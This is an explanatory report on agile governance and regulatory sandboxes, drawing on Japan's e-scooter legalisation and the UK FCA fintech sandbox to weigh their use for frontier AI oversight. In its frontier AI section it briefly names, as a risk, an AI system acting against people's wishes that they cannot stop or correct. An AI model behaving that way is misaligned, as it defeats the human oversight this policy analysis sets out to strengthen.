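# Agile governance and regulatory sandboxes as a model for overseeing frontier AI

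## What are agile governance and regulatory sandboxes?

Agile governance is a way of regulating technology in which governments, companies and others set goals, watch the results and revise the rules as evidence comes in. One of its main tools is the regulatory sandbox, a supervised, time-limited trial in which a company tests a product under rules that the regulator has relaxed, adapted or explained for the trial. Governments have used these methods for finance, electric scooters, drones, driverless cars and artificial intelligence (AI).

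Agile governance and regulatory sandboxes both respond to a problem of timing. A government that writes rules early has to guess at harms nobody has seen yet. If it waits, it gets evidence, but by then people have invested in the technology and built habits around it. For example, a city can ban a new kind of vehicle in its first month with little disruption, but without knowing how many people the vehicle would injure. Ten years later the city has good injury data, but so many commuters, repair shops and manufacturers depend on the vehicle that a ban is almost unthinkable. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in 1980, and others now call it the Collingridge dilemma. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling quote his central point that by the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow".

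As Genus and Stirling complain, people cite Collingridge's dilemma far more often than they engage with his proposed solution. He wanted decision-makers to prefer technologies whose mistakes they could find quickly and correct cheaply. He measured this by "control cost", the cost of applying a remedy once a decision turns out to be wrong. Many small power stations do better on this measure than a few huge ones. His warning signs were long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure, and his case studies included nuclear power and the US space shuttle. He also advised decision-makers to avoid decisions that they could not take in small steps. Agile governance adopts his trial-and-error approach, and much of the argument about AI is over whether that approach can work without also avoiding such decisions.

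### The basic terms

The World Economic Forum's white paper *Agile Governance* (2018) defines the term as "adaptive, human-centred, inclusive and sustainable policymaking" in which governments share the work with others. This is closer to a list of virtues than a definition. The Forum's follow-up toolkit for regulators, *Agile Regulation for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2020), more usefully contrasts "regulate and forget" with "adapt and learn". A town council adapts and learns when it lets cafés put tables on the street for one summer, counts the complaints and blocked pavements, and rewrites the permits before the next summer.

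The rules can be soft or hard. Soft law consists of guidelines, codes and commitments that carry no legal penalty when somebody breaks them, such as a pledge by food companies to put less salt in bread. Hard law is a legal duty backed by orders, fines or the loss of a licence, as when inspectors close a restaurant with rats in the kitchen. Agile governance may use either or both. Officials like soft law because they can update it quickly, but the OECD's *Practical Guidance on Agile Regulatory Governance to Harness Innovation*, written for a group of mostly rich democracies, warns against making it the default and sets conditions for its use. Governments should be able to get timely data on whether a voluntary code works, the interests of business and government should be close enough to each other, and there should be "credible sanction mechanisms" for misconduct.

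A performance-based rule states the required result and lets the company choose the method. For example, a rule might require food to be kept cold enough to be safe without specifying a model of refrigerator, so it won't need rewriting when better refrigerators are invented. The World Economic Forum toolkit acknowledges that some companies lack the skill or motive to work out what the goal requires of them, and that regulators may struggle to tell whether a company has met it.

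Regulatory capture is the steering of regulation towards the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public's, as when a taxi-licensing board run by taxi owners repeatedly decides that the town has enough taxis. An enforcement gap is the difference between what a rule or commitment requires and what an authority can detect and compel, as with a speed limit on a road with no cameras or patrols. Flexible regulation is exposed to both because it gives officials more discretion and brings them into close and repeated contact with the companies whose conduct they judge. The World Economic Forum toolkit therefore recommends keeping enforcement at arm's length from regulatory experiments, and the OECD suggests that an independent body could oversee any exemptions.

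### How a sandbox works

Programmers have long tested code in sandboxes, enclosed environments where a fault cannot damage the wider system. Financial regulators borrowed the term, beginning with Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) in the mid-2010s, according to the Datasphere Initiative's *Sandboxes for AI* (2025). There is still no agreed definition. The OECD guidance describes a limited waiver or flexibility that lets firms test under reduced requirements. The EU's AI Act, as quoted in Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026), describes a "controlled framework" in which a company develops and tests an AI system under a plan, for a limited time and under supervision. That wording does not require the authority to relax any rules. The term therefore covers both trials under lighter rules and trials under the ordinary rules with an official on hand to explain them.

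A company usually starts by submitting an application that describes its product, the rule that blocks it or leaves its position unclear, and the test it wants to run. At the FCA, a panel of senior decision-makers then assesses the application, which takes 8 to 12 weeks according to the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*. Unsuccessful companies cannot appeal.

Regulators use fairly similar selection criteria. CIPL's *Learning from Practice* (2025), a comparison by a think tank that favours wider use of sandboxes, lists real novelty, a likely benefit to society or individuals, a regulatory question difficult enough to justify a trial, and a product ready for testing. Many regulators also check an applicant's finances and compliance record. Supervision takes a lot of staff time, so the groups are small, often between four and twenty organisations according to the Future of Privacy Forum's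 *Balancing Innovation and Oversight*. This screening protects customers, but it also means that the regulator learns mostly about well-prepared volunteers.

Next the regulator and the company agree on limits. Under the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox* guidance, a test is expected to be short and involve few consumers. Across sandboxes in general, the Future of Privacy Forum found test periods from three months to two years. Limits can also apply to a place or a number of machines. In a San Francisco trial of shared electric scooters, described in the World Economic Forum toolkit, the city's transport agency reviewed 12 applications, gave permits to two companies and capped the scooters at 625 for the first six months. The cap could rise to 2,500 once the companies met certain criteria.

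Some regulators structure this widening as a series of gates. The Bank of England uses gates in a sandbox for digital securities, meaning shares and bonds that exist as entries in new kinds of electronic record. Latham & Watkins' *FCA Regulatory Sandboxes* reports that HSBC became the first entrant to pass the second gate in July 2026. It may now offer a live depository service, but only within the limits in its approval notice.

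During the test, the company shares data and reports problems as soon as they arise, in return for the flexibility it has received. At the FCA, each company has its own case manager. A careful regulator also decides beforehand what would end the trial early, such as a certain number of injuries, a leak of customer data or a company's failure to report. These stopping conditions get surprisingly little attention. The World Economic Forum toolkit divides a trial into six steps (planning, access, triage, dialogue, testing and learning), but none of them is a procedure for stopping. It leaves that to the safeguards and licence conditions that the regulator and the company agree on. If a city stops a scooter trial late, more people may get hurt, but it can still collect the scooters.

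The last stage is exit, when the company may get normal authorisation, the government may change the rules for everybody, or the product may be shut down. San Francisco ended its pilot by issuing permits to four companies, with conditions on parking, complaints and contact with local communities based on what the agency had learned. Exit is harder when the product needs a new law, because the trial can run out before legislators pass one. The regulator often writes a closing report, although in some places only other parts of government can read it.

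### What a sandbox is not

The World Economic Forum (2019) complained that people mistook sandboxes for "places where there are no rules". The confusion is understandable, because a sandbox may include any of several related tools that do suspend a rule.

A waiver lifts or changes a particular rule for a particular company, and a regulator can grant one without a trial. In a no-action letter, the regulator leaves the rule in place and promises only not to punish a breach. The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox* guidance sets out the limits of both. The FCA can waive some rules for a test, but not national or international law. Its no-action letters lapse when the test ends, cover only the FCA's own disciplinary action and do not reduce what a company may owe its customers.

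A pilot zone attaches the permission to a place: anyone who meets the conditions may run the product inside the boundary, without a trial designed around each company. With a sunset clause it is the law that has an end date, and it lapses unless legislators extend it. (A review clause is weaker, and only obliges somebody to look at the law again.)

Technical test environments let engineers try software on prepared data before customers use it. The FCA runs one, confusingly called the Digital Sandbox. The Datasphere Initiative calls such facilities "operational sandboxes" and uses "hybrid" for those that add a regulator's oversight. That oversight is the best single test of whether something is a regulatory sandbox. In CIPL's comparison, testbeds and "living labs" serve mainly to show whether a product works and whether people can use it. CIPL also points out that a company with a narrow legal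 question may need only an answer rather than a sandbox. Britain's data protection regulator offers such answers within 15 working days.

### Revising a rule and making it bind

How often an authority revises a rule is separate from whether companies have to obey it. Some frequently revised rules are binding and others are voluntary, and the same is true of rules that are rarely revised. Discussions of technology policy often miss this distinction and use "flexible" as though it meant "voluntary".

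| | Frequent revision | Rare revision |
|---|---|---|
| **Binding** | San Francisco's scooter permits, with a cap that could rise during the pilot and new conditions after it | Much of the US Code of Federal Regulations |
| **Not binding** | Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, which officials update as the technology and business practice change | The OECD's 2021 Recommendation on agile regulation, with a first review due within five years and later ones at least every ten |

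The American example comes from a Deloitte analysis, cited in the World Economic Forum toolkit, that found that 67% of the code's current sections have never been edited. Some rules are right the first time, but it is hard to believe that two thirds of them were. The OECD's place in the grid is slightly unfair, because a committee can amend the practical guidance that goes with the Recommendation at any time.

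One way to make rules both binding and easy to revise is for legislators to let an agency set the details. San Francisco's legislators passed a law allowing the city's transport agency to run a scooter pilot, and the agency then set the caps and permit conditions. The agency could allow more scooters without new legislation, and its permit conditions were still binding. Whether rules should carry penalties is therefore a separate question from how often they should change.

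### How the idea spread

The World Economic Forum's 2018 paper supplied the vocabulary, and its 2020 toolkit collected cases from around the world, while acknowledging that many had too little evidence of impact to recommend outright. Japan's government produced its own reports on agile governance. In October 2021 ministers adopted the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council for Agile Regulatory Governance to Harness Innovation* (2021), which is not legally binding. It asks governments to treat impact assessment, consultation and later evaluation as a repeating cycle, to scan for emerging technologies, to co-operate across borders, to regulate by outcomes, and to allow more supervised trials. It recommends soft law, or non-binding approaches, on the condition that governments can monitor the outcomes.

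Interest has kept growing. The World Economic Forum (2025) started a platform for regulatory innovation with the United Arab Emirates. According to MLex (2025), the OECD warned in October 2025 that overseeing AI through codes of practice and self-regulation could cause problems as researchers bring AI into heavily regulated fields such as synthetic biology. It recommended more agile oversight and more experiments, including sandboxes. This is consistent with its warning about self-regulation, since agile rules can be mandatory.

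### Frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the systems built on them. Frontier developers are the companies that train these models, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The severe risks at issue are that a model could help attackers break into the computer networks that hospitals, banks and power grids rely on, that it could help someone make a biological weapon, and that people could lose control of an AI system that acts against their wishes and be unable to stop or correct it. The OECD Recommendation lists unlikely events with large impacts among its reasons for a more agile approach. But Collingridge's warning signs count against this approach, because training a frontier model takes a great deal of capital and highly specialised data centres, and a released pathogen cannot be recalled at the end of a trial. Supervision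 is also a problem. Officials from seven countries compared their AI sandboxes at an OECD webinar in November 2025. According to the OECD's *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust*, one question still open afterwards was how public institutions could build the expertise to supervise a sandbox for frontier-level systems.

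## How does Japan's system work, and what happened with e-scooters?

Japan's government has developed an unusually detailed theory of agile governance and runs a national sandbox open to nearly every industry. Rented electric scooters passed through the sandbox, and there are now several years of records on their accidents. Under the theory, companies that hide accidents should face severe penalties, but the scooter law puts most of its penalties on riders.

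### Two cycles of revision

The theory comes from a study group of professors, lawyers and executives that the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) set up in 2019. The group published three reports, beginning with *Governance Innovation* (2020). It objected to laws that prescribe in detail what each industry must do. Such laws suit a slow-moving society in which people make the decisions and an inspector can check compliance once a year. They work badly for software because it changes quickly, nobody can fully predict how a machine-learning system will behave, and the company knows far more about the product than the ministry does.

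The group therefore favoured performance-based rules. Businesses, engineers, users and officials would together write non-binding standards on how to meet the goals in the law. Corporate governance codes often ask companies to "comply or explain", which lets a company stay silent as long as it complies. The group preferred "comply and explain", so that every company would have to show how it met the goals. Like the World Economic Forum, the group admitted that companies without experts may struggle with such rules, and it thought these companies might do far too much or too little to comply.

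In METI's 2021 report, the group arranged the process into two cycles. A ministry, company or community first analyses conditions and risks and sets a goal. In the inner cycle, it designs a system of rules, technology and staff, runs it in public view, evaluates the results, and redesigns the system if they fall short. METI's 2022 report compares this to the "plan, do, check, act" routine that many companies already use. The outer cycle revisits the conditions, the risks and the goal itself. With scooters, a ministry might use the inner cycle to test whether guards at rental points reduce drunk riding, and the outer cycle to reconsider whether anybody should ride a scooter in a city without a licence. The outer cycle is much harder to run honestly because, by then, people's businesses depend on the answer.

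The group thought constitutional values should develop slowly, through public deliberation, while the rules for a particular drone service might change often. It also accepted detailed, prescriptive rules where the risk of an accident is extremely high, and gave nuclear power plants as an example.

Companies have the central role in this scheme. They help write the rules, monitor their own conduct and explain it to outsiders. The government brings people together and designs incentives, and no longer writes, monitors and enforces every rule alone. Citizens judge the results as customers, voters and participants in consultations, though the group conceded that an ordinary shareholder or shopper has limited influence. Companies could write lenient rules for themselves and then assess their own compliance, and the group's main protection against this was the threat of punishment.

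### Penalties and reasons to report accidents

The study group always proposed combining soft law with penalties, despite the Japanese approach's reputation for softness. In 2020 it wanted penalties that grew with the harm to society and were large enough to make compliance worthwhile. In 2021 it suggested fines based on a company's turnover, certificates that a company would lose if convicted, and cash rewards for whistle-blowers in some fields. The fines were meant to frighten companies, because the group reasoned that a company would spend enough on prevention only if a conviction could threaten its survival.

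A company could escape most of this by finding the problem itself, reporting it, co-operating with investigators and taking effective steps to stop it happening again. The argument for this leniency starts with ordinary liability, under which a company is liable only if it has broken a rule or been careless. Its safest course is then to follow the letter of the rules and not look for other dangers. Strict liability makes the company pay for the harm whether or not it was at fault, so it has a reason to look for dangers, and it can add the expected cost of accidents to its price. But strict liability for harms nobody could have foreseen might scare companies away from new products altogether.

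The group's solution treated foreseeable and unforeseeable accidents differently. Under the 2022 version, a company starts out under strict criminal liability for an accident, and it hands over information in either case. If the risk was foreseeable, the company also compensates the victims. If nobody could have foreseen the accident, the company helps the investigation and promises to improve its product and organisation, and prosecutors defer the case. A company that refuses to co-operate or breaks its promise faces prosecution, substantial fines and the loss of its certificate. Insurance and public funds would help the victims.

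The system's weak point is the distinction between foreseeable and unforeseeable accidents. A company has a strong incentive to call an accident unforeseeable, and it usually holds most of the evidence. The group acknowledged in 2021 that moral hazard (carelessness by people who expect to escape the consequences) and regulatory capture could appear in the early stages. It expected the distinction to become clearer as investigators worked through more cases. That is reasonable for products that have many small accidents, but where accidents are rare, cases would accumulate very slowly.

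These penalties also needed new legislation. The group noted in 2020 that Japanese law held staff, but not their companies, criminally liable for product accidents, and that deferred prosecution would require changes to criminal procedure. Ministries could write guidelines and approve pilot trials without new laws, which may be why those parts of the theory are better known than the penalties.

### A sandbox for every industry

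Japan's sandbox began in June 2018 as a temporary scheme, and legislators made it permanent in 2021. It covers laws in all fields, from medicine to recycling, whereas Britain's version is run by a financial regulator.

A company first consults a team in the Cabinet Secretariat, the office that supports the prime minister and cabinet, so it doesn't have to work out which ministries its product concerns. The team also helps design the test and draft the application. According to *The Regulatory Sandbox*, the Cabinet Secretariat's guide for applicants, the company must say how the government could change the current rule while keeping its protections. The application then goes to the minister responsible for the rule. A committee of outside experts reviews the minister's opinion, including any reasons for refusal, and can send recommendations to ministers through the prime minister, an unusual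 power for an advisory body.

After the test, the responsible ministries must act on the results. The guide describes this as a duty to "eliminate or relax" regulations where necessary. It mentions no matching duty to tighten a rule if the test reveals a new danger.

The guide also advertises the chance to "try it first" outside existing regulations, yet a minister can't approve a plan that breaks existing law. Companies mostly get round this by designing tests that the law doesn't cover. One company tested a cryptocurrency trading platform for professionals free of charge, with few participants and for a limited time, so the test did not count as doing business. Estate agents sent contract documents electronically but also posted the paper copies that the law required. A drug company put vending machines inside a licensed shop, where a qualified person decided on each sale. Exemptions are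 possible but take longer to prepare, and the official list marks only one, for a 2020 insurance scheme in which members paid small sums to help each other. Testing in this way is cheap and fairly safe, but the trial often leaves out the situation that the law was written for.

By 19 March 2025 ministers had approved 33 plans. The figure of 29 that still circulates comes from *Japan's Regulatory Sandbox* (Okada, 2023), a presentation by a Cabinet Secretariat official, and counts approvals up to December 2022. Of the 152 participating organisations the government reports, 113 were property businesses taking part in a single test. Seven of the 33 plans concern versions of the same legal question, whether a blockchain record can make a transfer of rights binding on third parties.

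Use of the sandbox has slowed. Ministers approved 13 plans by the end of 2019 but only four between January 2023 and March 2025. A later count by METI (経済産業省, *規制のサンドボックス制度、グレーゾーン解消制度及び新事業特例制度の活用結果*, 2026) shows no approvals in the year to March 2026. That count covers only plans for which METI was a responsible ministry, 21 since the scheme began, so other ministries may have approved plans that year.

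Neither the guide nor Okada's presentation gives the number of tests that led to changes in the law. Okada offers two examples: the revision of the Road Traffic Act after the scooter tests, and special provisions on notifying people that a debt has changed hands, which later blockchain tests relied on. The real number may well be higher, but a scheme meant to improve laws ought to publish it.

In April 2026 Minoru Kiuchi, the minister for regulatory reform, told parliament that companies waited about eight months on average between first consultation and approval, and that about half started business within roughly a year of their trial. Some companies complained about the paperwork. Two months later, seven members of the Regulatory Reform Council, which advises the prime minister, quoted these figures in an opinion, *成長戦略の実現に向けた AI 時代の規制・制度改革に関する意見* (落合, 中室 and colleagues, 2026). It describes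 a deadlock in which ministries won't permit a trial until a company proves that its product is safe, and the company can't prove it without data from a trial.

The council's members asked for "modernisation", which they said includes creating new rules and strengthening old ones according to the risk. They wanted performance-based rules, faster revision and bolder trials. They also called stronger enforcement extremely important, and thought Japan's enforcement in digital technology and AI did not always compare well with other countries'. The first signatory, the lawyer Takafumi Ochiai, had sat on METI's study group, so the request seems meant to draw attention to stricter rules and enforcement, a less discussed part of agile governance, rather than to oppose the approach. Five months later, the government outlined penalties for its AI law.

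### From a campus to the public road

Electric scooters show how a sandbox test can lead to a law. On 17 October 2019, ministers approved sandbox plans from two rental companies, Luup and mobby ride. At the time, riding an electric scooter on a public road without a driving licence was illegal. Both companies wanted to rent to people without licences, so they ran their tests on university campuses, where the roads resembled public ones but were not legally public. Luup's test was approved to run until December 2019 and mobby ride's until April 2020. The guide describes the safety assessment as a questionnaire survey covering speed, where people rode, helmets and other matters.

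In July 2020 the Regulatory Reform Council recommended further trials to examine where scooters should travel and what standards they should meet. It wanted the government to use the results when considering who could ride, what safety measures to require and how to classify the vehicles. Wider trials followed in 2021. That June the cabinet promised to review the rules in light of the trials, and the police convened a panel of experts. Parliament passed a revised Road Traffic Act in April 2022, and it took effect on 1 July 2023, less than four years after the first approvals.

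The National Police Agency set out the new rules in its slides for a council hearing, *特定小型原動機付自転車の概要について* (2025). The law created a class of small motorised vehicles with a top speed of 20 kilometres per hour. Anyone aged 16 or over can ride one without a licence. The vehicle must have a number plate and insurance, and must normally keep to the left edge of the road. It may use certain pavements if its design limits it to 6 kilometres per hour there. Riders have a duty to try to wear a helmet, but face no penalty if they don't. The police explained that scooters about as big and as fast as bicycles should follow roughly the same rules as bicycles.

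The law requires much less of the rental companies. They must try to educate their customers about safety, but unlike car rental companies, they don't need a business licence. The other rules for them are in guidelines that a council of officials and businesses agreed on in March 2023. Under these guidelines, rental companies make every new user pass a traffic test with full marks and can suspend people who break the rules. The scooter system therefore regulates riders and vehicles through hard law, but operators mostly through soft law. METI's study group had wanted companies to face the heavy sanctions because they design the product and hold the data.

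### Accidents since July 2023

Riders were involved in 85 accidents in the first six months under the new law, and in 204 in the same months of 2024. Jiji Press' *10 Pct of E-Scooter Accidents Caused by Drunken Driving in Japan* (2026) gives figures for 2025 from the government's white paper on traffic safety. The Tokyo figures below come from *特定小型原動機付自転車の交通事故発生状況* (2026), by the metropolitan government's 東京都都民安全総合対策本部, and those for 2025 are provisional.

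| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **All accidents** | 338 | 386 |
| Collisions with cars and other four-wheeled vehicles | 114 | 168 |
| Accidents with no other party | 100 | 87 |
| Collisions with bicycles | 54 | 57 |
| All others, including pedestrians | 70 | 74 |
| **Accidents involving drunk riding** | 51 | 43 |
| **Accidents in Tokyo** | 244 | 280 |

Growth slowed to 14% in 2025, and collisions with four-wheeled vehicles account for all of the net increase. But people were also riding much more. Downloads of one large rental app rose from 2.4 million in March 2024 to 4.3 million in February 2025. At the hearing in May 2025, a senior police official named Abe argued that accidents had not risen sharply compared with the spread of scooters (規制改革推進会議, *第６回 スタートアップ・イノベーション促進ワーキング・グループ 議事録*, 2025).

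The police also pointed out that scooter accidents were about as severe as bicycle accidents. In 2024, 10.0% of the people hurt or killed in scooter accidents died or suffered serious injuries, against 10.4% for bicycles. One person died, a man in his sixties who wasn't wearing a helmet when he fell from a rented vehicle in Okinawa. These percentages don't show whether riding a scooter is more dangerous per kilometre than riding a bicycle, because they measure only how severe accidents are. The comparison requires the number of accidents per kilometre ridden, and the head of another rental company, OpenStreet, suggested at the hearing that operators pool their data to calculate it.

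Scooters look worse than bicycles in two comparisons, the first of which concerns alcohol. Scooter riders had been drinking in 15% of their accidents in 2024, compared with 0.6% for bicycles and 0.5% for ordinary mopeds. Of the 51 scooter accidents involving alcohol, 35 happened between midnight and six in the morning, when the trains have mostly stopped and a rented scooter near a bar is a tempting way home. In November 2024 the police asked operators for stronger measures, and the companies expanded their use of guards at rental points and stopped rentals at some times and places. Drunk-riding accidents then fell from 51 to 43 while total accidents rose. This is encouraging, but a difference of eight could easily be chance, and the police had also been cracking down.

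The other is about who gets hurt. In 2024, 110 of the 348 casualties among riders and the other main parties to scooter accidents, or 32%, were not on the scooter. The equivalent share for bicycles was 5%. Abe replied that most scooter trips are in Tokyo, where pedestrians, cyclists and cars share crowded streets, and that a fairer comparison is with rental bicycles there, where 19% of accidents injured somebody other than the rider. That explains much of the gap but not obviously all of it, although the 32% and 19% figures are calculated slightly differently.

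### Nearly two violations per scooter

The number of traffic violations alarmed people most. Police recorded 7,130 in the second half of 2023 and 41,246 in 2024. Japan had 22,321 registered scooters of this class in April 2024, so the 2024 total was about 1.8 violations per registered scooter.

But few people own an e-scooter. Rented vehicles accounted for 90% of scooter accidents, which suggests that they also account for most of the travel. One rented scooter may carry several riders in a day, each of whom can break a rule. Dividing by app downloads instead gives roughly one violation for every 60 to 105 downloads, depending on the month used. That understates the rate per rider, because some people download the app and never ride. The figure also covers only one company. The rate per rider is somewhere between the rates per registered scooter and per download, and the rate per kilometre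 is unknown. The number of registered scooters also comes from early in the year, and the fleet was growing.

Policing changed too. According to Abe, the police deliberately focused on scooters in 2024 to get people used to the new rules. When officers look harder for violations, they find more, even if riders' behavior hasn't changed. So the near sixfold rise from the second half of 2023 to the whole of 2024 (about threefold after adjusting for the longer period) reflects police priorities as much as riders' behavior.

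Comparing the total with bicycles is harder still. Since July 2023, officers have been able to issue a "blue ticket", a fine for minor violations, for most scooter offences. Cyclists had no such system until April 2026, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Logs Record-High Pedestrian-Cyclist Accidents in 2025* (2026). In 2024, an officer could therefore record a scooter rider's offence much more easily than the same offence by a cyclist.

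Six in ten violations were for riding in the wrong place, such as on the pavement or against the traffic, and almost a quarter were for running red lights. Another 928 involved obstructing pedestrians. A large share of riders either did not know the basic rules or ignored them, even though the rental companies had required customers to answer every question correctly in a test on them. OpenStreet's head thought many violations happened because riders were unsure of the rules. If so, passing a test in an app at sign-up does little to ensure that riders know the rules a month later.

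### What the trials could not show

The campus tests could show whether people without licences were able to control a scooter and how safe they felt. But they were unlikely to reveal the problems that came later, partly because accidents are rare. At the 2024 accident rate, 100 scooters on trial for three months would have about 0.4 accidents in total. A trial of that size would have about a two in three chance of recording no accidents. If the scooters were twice as dangerous, the chance would still be nearly one in two.

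The setting mattered as well, because few campuses have bars outside a station that has closed for the night, and volunteers in a supervised daytime test have little reason to ride drunk or run a red light to save a minute. In another example, OpenStreet offered rental bicycles with and without helmets attached, and customers used the ones without helmets more. That would be hard to predict from a questionnaire, because people may sincerely approve of helmets and still not want to wear one that a stranger has just worn.

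A trial with two rental companies also could not show much about the scooters that other businesses would sell once the law allowed it. After the transport ministry set technical standards, more than half of the vehicles submitted for checks at first failed in some way, and manufacturers had to correct them. The ministry later examined 46 models sold mainly through online marketplaces, and 20 failed. It asked sellers to fix the vehicles they had already sold, but could not reach every owner. By May 2025 it was publishing the names of 15 such models to discourage resale.

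The campus tests were still useful because they gave the ministries something concrete to discuss, and the street trials of 2021 came much closer to ordinary use. But most of the learning about drunk riding, faulty imports and ignored rules took place after legalisation, with the public as participants. METI's theory allows for that, as long as officials watch the results and can act on them. The police counted accidents carefully and, after the first year, asked operators to revise their traffic test. The companies added questions and made existing users retake it.

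This happened in the inner cycle, and the outer cycle changed much less. Council member Toshio Taki said at the 2025 hearing that it was unusual for regulatory reformers to return within a few years to a field they had opened up. Another member, Tamako Mitarai, asked whether the government should reconsider letting scooters switch into a slow mode and use pavements. The police answered that pavement accidents were not especially common and that they would keep watching. They had some evidence for this, since 23% of scooter-pedestrian collisions happened on pavements, compared with 47% of bicycle-pedestrian collisions. Nobody from the government proposed revisiting the decision to drop the licence requirement.

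### The operators and the rules

The rental companies took part at every stage. Luup's chief executive, Daiki Okai, also chairs the Micromobility Promotion Association, which operators formed before the law changed. Okai told the hearing that the association was founded to build a system of self-regulation, promote scooters to the public as safe, and advance trials and commercial use. It was therefore both writing safety rules for its members and campaigning for their product.

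Operators also had a formal role alongside officials. In February 2022, two months before parliament passed the law, the police set up the council of ministries and businesses that later wrote the operators' guidelines and had met 11 times by March 2025. Including the companies made sense because they know where their scooters go, who rides them and which customers keep breaking the rules. Mitarai asked the association at the hearing for more detailed accident data. The companies can also act faster than a legislature. Luup, for example, had begun using satellite positioning to detect riders in forbidden parks or going the wrong way on main roads. But the arrangement left the government relying on the companies for information about whether their own measures were working.

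Some of the strongest support for the existing rules came from outside the industry. Masakazu Masujima, a lawyer who had served on METI's study group, sent the hearing a written comment suggesting that critics might be prejudiced against scooters. He argued that the problem was how the authorities enforced the rules, not the rules themselves, and warned that compulsory helmets would destroy the market for shared scooters. The warning may be right, given OpenStreet's experience, but the case against compulsory helmets also depends on how many injuries they would prevent and how much the scooters are worth to their users. The council staff's summary of his comment gave no figures for either.

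Mitarai focused more on the companies. She said Luup was investing in safety, but a cheaper rival might enter the market and spend nothing on it. The association's members follow its voluntary rules, but it has no power over companies that don't join. She suggested that the government license rental businesses and require them to operate safely. This would shift some of the burden from riders to companies, as METI's study group had intended. Established operators would probably have little trouble getting a licence, because they already do much of what it would likely require, but new competitors would find it harder.

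## Do financial sandboxes help firms, customers or regulators?

Financial sandboxes have run for longer and admitted more companies than Japan's campus scooter tests, which were too small to show how often people would get hurt. Economists have therefore been able to study financial sandboxes statistically, mostly looking at whether companies raise money. Companies in the British sandbox seem to attract more investment than similar companies elsewhere, although economists disagree about whether the sandbox is the cause. There is much less evidence about the effects on customers, even though protecting them is one of the main purposes of financial regulation.

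### The British sandbox

The FCA opened its sandbox in mid-2016. According to its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017), applicants had to meet the usual criteria of novelty, benefit, need and readiness, and carry out or support financial business in the UK. Companies entered in cohorts and tested for about six months. After the seventh cohort, in 2021, the FCA switched to assessing applications as they came in.

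Most start-ups entered the sandbox with a restricted authorisation, a licence that covers only the test. Without one, a start-up would need full authorisation just to find out whether anybody wanted its product. The restrictions are legally binding and can limit the number or type of customers. The FCA's *Default standards for sandbox testing parameters* sets a strict limit on the size of each test, but also states that tests should have enough customers to produce useful statistics. As in the scooter trials, these aims conflict when the harm is rare.

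The FCA also set compensation rules to suit each product. Several companies tested sending money abroad through digital currencies, and the FCA often made them guarantee a full refund if the money went missing. Another company promised to sell a customer's home within 90 days or lend the customer 95% of the home's value interest-free. The FCA made that company hold extra capital to pay for those loans. Every company also needed a plan for ending its test at any point with little harm to customers. One company used its plan in the first year because too few people had signed up.

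Some products were too heavily regulated to test. Start-ups that wanted to underwrite insurance themselves often could not meet the requirements for becoming an insurer, even for a small trial. They could sell policies underwritten by an established insurer instead, but then the trial showed little about whether a new kind of insurer could pay its claims.

The FCA (2026) released these figures in response to a freedom of information request. They leave out January to March 2024, which the FCA did not report separately.

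| Period | Applications | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Seven cohorts, 2016–2021 | 501 | 166 |
| After the last cohort, to December 2022 | 77 | 2 |
| 2023 | 51 | 4 |
| Year to March 2025 | 52 | 16 |
| Year to March 2026 | 142 | 14 |

The FCA accepted a third of sandbox applicants in the cohort years and about a tenth in the latest year. Part of the drop is due to timing, because the FCA publishes a company's name only when testing begins and some recent applicants are still waiting for a decision. But the FCA is also admitting fewer companies, even though applications have reached a record. It admitted more than 30 a year on average in the cohort years, about twice as many as in either of the last two years.

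Three quarters of the companies in the first cohort of the FCA's sandbox completed their tests, and around 90% of those went on towards a wider launch. After filing a final report to leave the sandbox, a company can ask the FCA to lift the restrictions on its licence. The FCA reported in 2017 that "the majority" of companies with restricted authorisations had gone on to get full ones, but didn't give a number. By April 2019, 41 companies had received a restricted authorisation or a change to an existing licence for a test, according to the FCA's *The Impact and Effectiveness of Innovate* (2019).

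In that evaluation the FCA also reported that it decided sandbox companies' applications for authorisation about 40% faster than ordinary ones. That figure leaves out the weeks of help the companies received before applying. The FCA found that 76% of the first cohort were still active in the UK about two years later, compared with 57% of the companies it had turned down. With only 24 companies in one group and about 45 in the other, this gap of 19 percentage points could well be due to chance. Even if it isn't, it may reflect selection, because the FCA had picked the companies it thought were better prepared. The FCA acknowledged that it could not know how each company would have done without its help.

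### Does entry help companies raise money?

Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, tried to solve this problem. They used PitchBook, a commercial database of investment deals, to follow British financial technology companies from the start of 2014 to mid-2019. They found 106 of the 118 companies they counted in the first five cohorts. Removing large companies and those with missing data left 56.

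The FCA chose the sandbox companies for their promise, so simply comparing them with other start-ups would be misleading. Cornelli and colleagues therefore began by comparing sandbox companies with each other, since the five cohorts started on different dates between November 2016 and April 2019. For example, the FCA eventually chose both a company that entered in November 2016 and one that entered in July 2018, but only the first was in the sandbox during 2017. If the first company's fundraising rose that year and the second's didn't, the sandbox may be the reason. The calculation also removes the effects of lasting differences between companies and of changes that affect all of them at once, such as an investment boom.

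The method assumes that the two companies would have followed the same trend if neither had entered. To check this, Cornelli and colleagues compared early and late entrants. The two groups were similar in age and in whether they already had revenue, with a few differences, such as more male chief executives in the third cohort. Companies about to enter also weren't already raising more money than those that would enter later.

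On average, a company had a 6.1% chance of raising money in a given quarter. Entering the sandbox added 3.1 percentage points, an increase of about half. Cornelli and colleagues also estimated that the amount raised rose by about 15%, or $700,000 at the average deal size of $4.7 million. The effect peaked in the third quarter after entry and faded after about two years.

They then matched 54 sandbox companies with 158 that never entered but were similar in age, industry, location and the chief executive's gender. The results were almost the same, at 15.1% for the amount raised and 3.3 percentage points for the chance of raising any money. The published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), also reported that sandbox companies were more likely to survive and filed more patents.

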